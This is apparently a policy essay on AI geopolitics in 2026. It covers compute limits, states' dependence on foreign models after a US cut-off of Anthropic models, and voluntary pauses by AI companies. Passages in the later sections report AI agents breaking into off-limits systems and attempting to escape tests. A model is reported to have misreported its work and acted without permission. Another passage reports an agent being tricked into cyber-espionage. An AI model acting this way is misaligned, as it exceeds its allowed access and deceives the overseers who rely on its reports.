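| Better algorithms cut the compute that training needs | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

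Better algorithms weaken a limit on compute more than anything else does. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 1,200 four years from now at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 two years from now at the fast rate. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips, but they would have trouble finding 30, which would fit in an ordinary office.

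A finished model is even harder to control. Training it may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few can run it, and a country that had deleted such a model could not prove that no copies were left. If Barnett is right, waiting for China to agree before slowing down also has a downside. A later government could reverse China's refusal to accept inspection, but a dangerous model that an American company trained in the meantime would remain a problem for any agreement that followed.

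## States that rely on other countries' AI

The United States can slow its AI development and speed up again because it has the chips, the companies and the researchers. Most other states rent AI from abroad, and going without a frontier model is hardly a choice for them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China. A state that rents its AI has little reason to fear a preventive attack, since it isn't building anything that would frighten a rival. Its main worry is that the supplier's government will use the dependence against it.

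### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe everyone.

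Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its link to all the others, so exclusion is a serious threat.

A state that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that control. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but had no legal means of cutting other states off. The table applies these two effects, watching and cutting off, to AI.

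| Layer | Cutting off | Watching | How soon a cut-off hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse export licences | Licence applications show who is buying | Over years, because installed chips keep working |
| Cloud services | Close foreign accounts | The provider sees who uses how much computing power | Within hours or days |
| Model access | Block foreign users | The provider can store questions and answers | Within hours |
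| Updates | Withhold new versions and repairs | Requests for support reveal what a customer runs | Over months, as the old version falls behind |

A supplier's government could use customer data to learn which foreign ministries and companies would suffer most from a cut-off, even if the supplier keeps that data for an innocent purpose. For example, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse.

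An AI model is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT in one respect. A hospital gains little from other hospitals using the same model, so it can change suppliers without waiting for them to switch. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than models.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

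This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. The legal basis was uncertain because export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. Still, the United States had found a way to immediately cut other countries off from a digital service.

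The US government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). On 17 June President Macron led talks at the G7 summit on getting access through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, all American. Users abroad got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The EU waited about three months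 for Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Washington had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and foreign users lost access as a side effect. The cut-off was not coercion of Europe, because Washington demanded nothing from European governments. But it showed what a deliberate threat could do, and the way access returned showed that Washington could choose who got it first.

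The United Arab Emirates has already accepted political conditions for access to American AI. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and it agreed a framework with the United States for a huge data-centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This was closer to an ordinary bargain than to coercion, since the UAE was gaining something new. It would be coercion if the United States later threatened to switch off the campus's chips or models unless the UAE made further concessions.

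Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, also describe an earlier attempt to rank countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. The same rules gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and capped how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rules that May, before their main obligations took effect.

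Access to Fable returned within weeks, so the June 2026 cutoff may be an isolated case. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt it, because governments tend to reuse tools that have worked. They point out that a June executive order set up government reviews of frontier models before release, and that other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

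Using the tool also weakens it. Days after the directive, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a model users could download and run themselves, and Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would lean towards such Chinese models. In November the Trump administration tried to upgrade its AI alliance and met resistance in Europe, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

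### Cyber defence without the best models

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the leading public models could at first barely begin a simulated attack on a company network, but that eighteen months later they could get through more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

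Cutting off a state's access to foreign AI takes tools away from its defenders but not from its attackers. Spies and criminals can misuse closed models through ordinary accounts, or download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards. The state could therefore face attacks that use near-frontier AI while its own defenders rely on older models.

In July 2026, British and American government testers measured how much worse an open-weight substitute might be. They compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models, which they ran with safeguards switched off.

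| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser engine, out of 41, that the model used to run code of its choice | 0 | About 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network intrusion | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

These tests measure how well a model attacks, but they are also relevant to defense, because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. A country that had only Kimi K3 would probably miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could exploit.

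Most successful intrusions still rely on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Much defensive work, including sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think a country with little money would almost certainly gain more from fixing basic security than from training a model. They acknowledge that the evidence about the 2025 spying campaign comes from Anthropic alone.

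### What the options cost

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. A country could train its own model and still depend on an American cloud company to run it. One that only ran a downloaded model in its own data centre would be better protected against a cut-off like that of June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask which layers a state controls, and at what cost, rather than whether it has its own model.

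| Option | Rough cost | What the state still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| National frontier model | $1–3 billion to train one model in late 2027, plus $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Foreign chips, and spending that rises every year |
| Joint project | The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion | Foreign chips and agreement among the partners |
| Open-weight model run at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Foreign chips and foreign developers' future releases |
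| Several suppliers | Extra contracts and regular testing | The suppliers' governments |
| A chokepoint of its own | Decades of industrial development | Customers and foreign parts |

Almost no country can build its own frontier model. The cost of the final training run has increased about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Britain plans to spend £2 billion on expanding its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of electricity, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

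**A joint project** lets states share the cost, but it may not reach the frontier. The EU plans four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American data centre. An EU envoy said in late November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The partners would also have to agree on who controls the result.

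**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download, are much cheaper because someone else has paid for the training. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says one of their attractions is that no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true of copies already on a state's own computers, but Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next generation, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A state also needs the hardware to run its copy, and Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 linked AI chips.

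**Contracts with several suppliers** protect a state if one company fails or raises its prices, but not from Washington if all the companies are American. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an open-weight model in reserve.

A state with **a chokepoint of its own** could threaten to retaliate if its access to AI were cut off. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so in principle the Netherlands could respond by withholding them. But this would take effect slowly, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. ASML also makes crucial light sources in California, which gives Washington leverage over the company. So far the Netherlands has used its position mostly in line with American policy, by refusing to let China buy the best machines.

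### Does a second-rank model reduce coercion?

Supporters of national models argue that even a mediocre one makes a state harder to coerce. A hypothetical example shows why this could be true. Suppose that losing access to foreign models would cost a country $500 million a month for six months. To avoid that loss, it might accept demands that cost it up to $3 billion. If a domestic substitute could do 70 percent of the work, the loss would fall to $900 million, and the country might refuse demands that cost more than that.

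A downloaded open-weight substitute that did the same 70 percent of the work as a national model would give the same protection for much less money. Training a model at home adds protection mainly if good open-weight models stop being released, or if a government doesn't trust the ones it can download.

That insurance can cost less than staying at the frontier, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for training. If that amount halves about every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. For an eighth of the price, a state could keep the ability to train models two years behind the best, though it would still need skilled researchers.

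Critics reply that such a model would still run on foreign chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that about 70 percent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concluded that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

The critics are right, but losing access to a foreign model hurts a country sooner than losing access to new chips. Washington took away Fable 5 in an evening. If it stopped selling chips to a country that ran its own models, the chips already there would work for years, although the country could not easily expand its computing capacity. It would have time to negotiate or find another supplier. Having its own second-rank model therefore helps a country against a threat to switch off a service, but does much less against a rival that uses better AI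 to break into its networks.

States have faced a similar dependence in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a sign that allies will pay for duplicates when they cannot fully trust assurances. But unlike Galileo, which remains a good substitute for GPS, an AI model soon falls behind unless its owner keeps spending.

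### The comparison with an ally's nuclear protection

A state that rents frontier AI is in some ways like South Korea under American protection. It saves the cost of building the capability but depends on another government's decisions. Having some capability at home, whether enrichment technology or a stored model, makes that government's threats less frightening. Gerzhoy argues that a protector has more leverage if it can leave without much harm to itself, and the same applies to a supplier of AI. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so a long cut-off would hurt them, but the June directive showed that their government may act anyway.

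AI supplied by another country protects a state differently from an ally's nuclear weapons. The weapons can deter an invasion without leaving the ally's control, but a model helps defend a hospital's network only while the hospital can use it. A supplier can also withdraw one product from one group of users and restore it later. That is a far smaller step than abandoning an ally to invasion, so a threat to do it is easier to believe in a dispute over trade or regulation.

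Building a substitute for another country's AI is also much safer than building one for its nuclear protection. South Korea's plutonium plans alarmed American officials, who feared that its neighbours would respond. A state that runs an open-weight model or trains a second-rank one threatens nobody, so its main cost is money. It can also run a Chinese model at home while renting an American one, although it could hardly rely on both countries for nuclear protection. The UAE's bargain suggests that Washington may try to limit states' use of both countries' models.

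Losing access to AI does not cancel a military alliance. When Fable 5 went offline, Britain and France still had their nuclear weapons and Germany still had NATO's protection. A supplier could have put pressure on their economies and cyber defences, but it could not have used the cut-off alone to threaten their survival.

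## An AI company that restrains itself

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company complied within hours. It had two of the world's best AI models but no way to retaliate. A company that slows down has to deal with its own government as well as rivals and investors, and none of them threatens it the way one state threatens another.

### What carries over from states to companies

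Customers and investors can coerce a company, in Schelling's sense, by threatening to leave or withhold money unless it moves faster. A government can go further and ban a product. A competitor that wins a slower company's customers is not coercing it, because the competitor makes no demand and would take the customers anyway.

A company cannot lawfully use its model to hurt anyone in retaliation. The most it can do is refuse to sell, which hurts only a buyer who can't get something nearly as good elsewhere. Most buyers can, since the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other in capability.

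The time needed to regain the capability still matters. A company that slows down keeps its chips and most of its knowledge, but its staff and customers may leave and, unlike a state, it can go bankrupt. A company also has a substitute for the protection it gave up that states lack, because a court can order a government to stop punishing it.

Investors' power is more indirect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. That makes it harder to sue them over a pause, but shareholders can still sell their shares, and new investors can stay away. OpenAI put off its stock market listing in 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its own listing that November.

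### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-known promise by an AI company to stop if necessary. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. If the models' capabilities outpaced the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording that PC Gamer quotes. The promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

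Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The company also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes that passage and points out that Anthropic would now pause only if its own leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

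Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for regular risk reports, with rules for outside review, and lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

A company might reasonably commit to pausing only when it is in the lead, because nobody else is ahead of it then, and a pause by a company in third place changes little. But companies keep their best models private for months, so a company that would rather not pause can nearly always doubt that it is leading.

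The change also shows how weakly the old promise was enforced, since the only penalty for breaking it was damage to Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. If that view spreads, people will be less likely to believe the next company that makes such a promise.

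### Pausing without a promise

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, it and OpenAI both paused training anyway because their AI agents had broken into off-limits systems. The table draws on *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) and on reports of the later steps.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Summer pause | Several weeks, for unreleased models | Two weeks, for some training |
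| What prompted it | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test | Its models had broken into the company Hugging Face |
| New controls | Software that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person | Alerts to safety staff within 30 minutes, and an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the problem in that time |
| Autumn steps | Delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Paused training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
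| What prompted them | Precaution, with no new incident | Agents had entered government websites without permission, and the new model did badly in safety tests |

Anthropic also moved researchers from training new models to working on safeguards, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reassigned teams had to meet security targets before they could return to their old jobs.

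This was a change of position for OpenAI. In June it had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September it said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. We therefore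 can't infer much from this decision about what the company would do with a dangerous model that sold well.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. An unannounced pause of unknown length gives a rival no reason to slow down too, because the pause may be over before the rival hears of it.

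### Outside evaluators and a six-week delay

To deal with verification, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators from organisations such as the research group METR. Amodei wrote that they would see the training process as well as finished models, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. They would have desks, badges and company laptops. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

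In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that the evaluators had started work and proposed a law to require them at every frontier company. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment. It had also delayed the main training run for its next model, mostly to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

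The delay does much less to slow AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay. The waiting period sounds shorter but would do more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all office work by about four.

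| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, Anthropic can take steps like these without losing much of its lead. The steps would also add little safety beyond what the security and alignment teams achieve with the extra time.

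### Critics of voluntary restraint

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, told the companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that if they did not want superintelligence, the simplest course was for them "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he objected to the competition-law waiver and approval system they wanted in return. He argued that the waiver would let them form a cartel and that the approval system would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

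Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone without anyone's permission, as the pauses show. His advice to agree on a slowdown is harder to follow. About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had made such an agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joint restraint, even though restraining themselves together would protect each company from losing customers to the others.

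Amodei now says that complying with a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits, which meets one of Sacks's objections. But liability applies after the harm is done, and a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, attacks the plan from the other side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose ruinous fines. He also asks who will pay Anthropic's evaluators. He argues that they won't be independent if the company's backers pay them as much as its engineers earn, and that they will end up applying for jobs there if they earn a fifth as much. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books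 before the energy company collapsed.

This is a strong objection to the voluntary scheme. An evaluator that the company can dismiss can only penalize it through publicity, which has already proved a weak penalty in the case of the scaling policy. The objection is weaker against the law Amodei proposed in November, which would let the government block a release or a training run, but until Congress passes a law like that, Anthropic's restraint remains voluntary.

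### The dispute with the defence department

Anthropic has also come under pressure for a different kind of restraint, limiting how customers may use its models. The US defence department wanted to use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. In a company statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

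According to the statement, officials had threatened to force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was a danger.

This was compellence with a clear demand and a deadline, and it failed. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, a measure meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

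The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic filed two suits in March, one in a federal court in San Francisco and one in the appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment, but together they left Anthropic free to work with other agencies and shut out of defence contracts.

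Anthropic was worth threatening because it had a leading model. The department would hardly have considered using an emergency law to obtain a mediocre one. The model also gave the company some leverage, since it could withhold what officials wanted, but OpenAI's agreement showed how quickly officials could turn to another supplier. Anthropic was better protected by the courts and by its private customers, whose revenue made the lost contracts bearable. A company that sold mainly to the government would have found it much harder to refuse.

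The June export directive followed a similar pattern. Officials acted because they thought Anthropic's best model was dangerous in the wrong hands. They would not have had that worry about a company two years behind.

### The request to stop work on cryptography

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the administration asked the labs to pause. Some officials feared that China might steal the work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives this account and adds that it is unclear whether every lab complied.

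The New York Times had reported the request three days earlier. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the newspaper said the agency had asked both companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency is also considering tighter restrictions.

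On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

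They announced no pause and defended the research by saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. But they are restricting access to the research, according to Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026). In July, by contrast, Anthropic openly published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could say in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that neither attack affected any system in use.

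No report mentions a threat behind the request, so on present evidence it was not coercion. Still, the companies had seen that refusing could hurt them. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. A company would find it hard to refuse a request from an agency with that much influence.

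As in the nuclear cases, the request also raises the question of what happens if only one side stops. The joint statement notes that labs outside the United States are doing research too. If Chinese researchers had found the same weaknesses after the Americans stopped looking, the pause would have deprived defenders of warning. But if they had stolen the American work, the research itself would have caused the damage. Restricting access while speeding up the repairs is a sensible response to both dangers. It works whether or not anyone else shows restraint, because a system that has moved to the new standards no longer has the weakness.

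The companies got a say in the timing of disclosure because they had made the discovery. Only a company at the frontier could have had that kind of influence.

### Does a cautious company have to stay at the frontier?

Amodei's case for staying in the race rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top". Several companies can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not any one of them takes part, and its danger depends on how carefully they build it. A careful company at the frontier can develop safety methods that others adopt, and it can also compete for talent. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

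Some evidence supports this. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators within days of Anthropic doing so, and the White House has since urged similar steps on the whole industry. A firm with an outdated model would probably have had less effect. It would also have had no frontier models of its own to study, and researchers are finding the new kinds of misbehaviour in the current frontier models.

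Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and says that a company can pull others upward without leading, though less strongly. The argument therefore supports staying close to the frontier but gives no reason to push the frontier forward. A company that really relied on this argument could let a rival release the more capable model first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to lead induces others to race too. Any company can also use the same reasoning, since each can believe it is more careful than whoever would replace it and point to the others as proof that the race will go on regardless.

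Suppose, as an invented example, that five companies are in the race. Each adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up the race and removes 1 by setting a good example, a net increase of 2. If one leaves, less careful rivals take over its staff and customers and add 4 points instead. Each company therefore keeps the risk lower by staying, because someone else would do the work if it left. But the risk with all five in the race is 10 points, and it would be zero if they all stopped together, because nobody else would take over the work.

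China complicates this, since the five would not include every developer. But the example shows why the argument is not simply an excuse. If the numbers are right, one company leaving on its own would make things worse, and the remedy is an agreement that binds everyone, which Amodei has asked for. The argument would be an excuse if a company used it while resisting such an agreement, or if the company were no more careful than its rivals, which its own staff are badly placed to judge.

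A company's promise to restrain itself would be more convincing if the company said in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what finding would persuade it. Anthropic's first scaling policy came closer because it tied a pause to tests that the company might fail.
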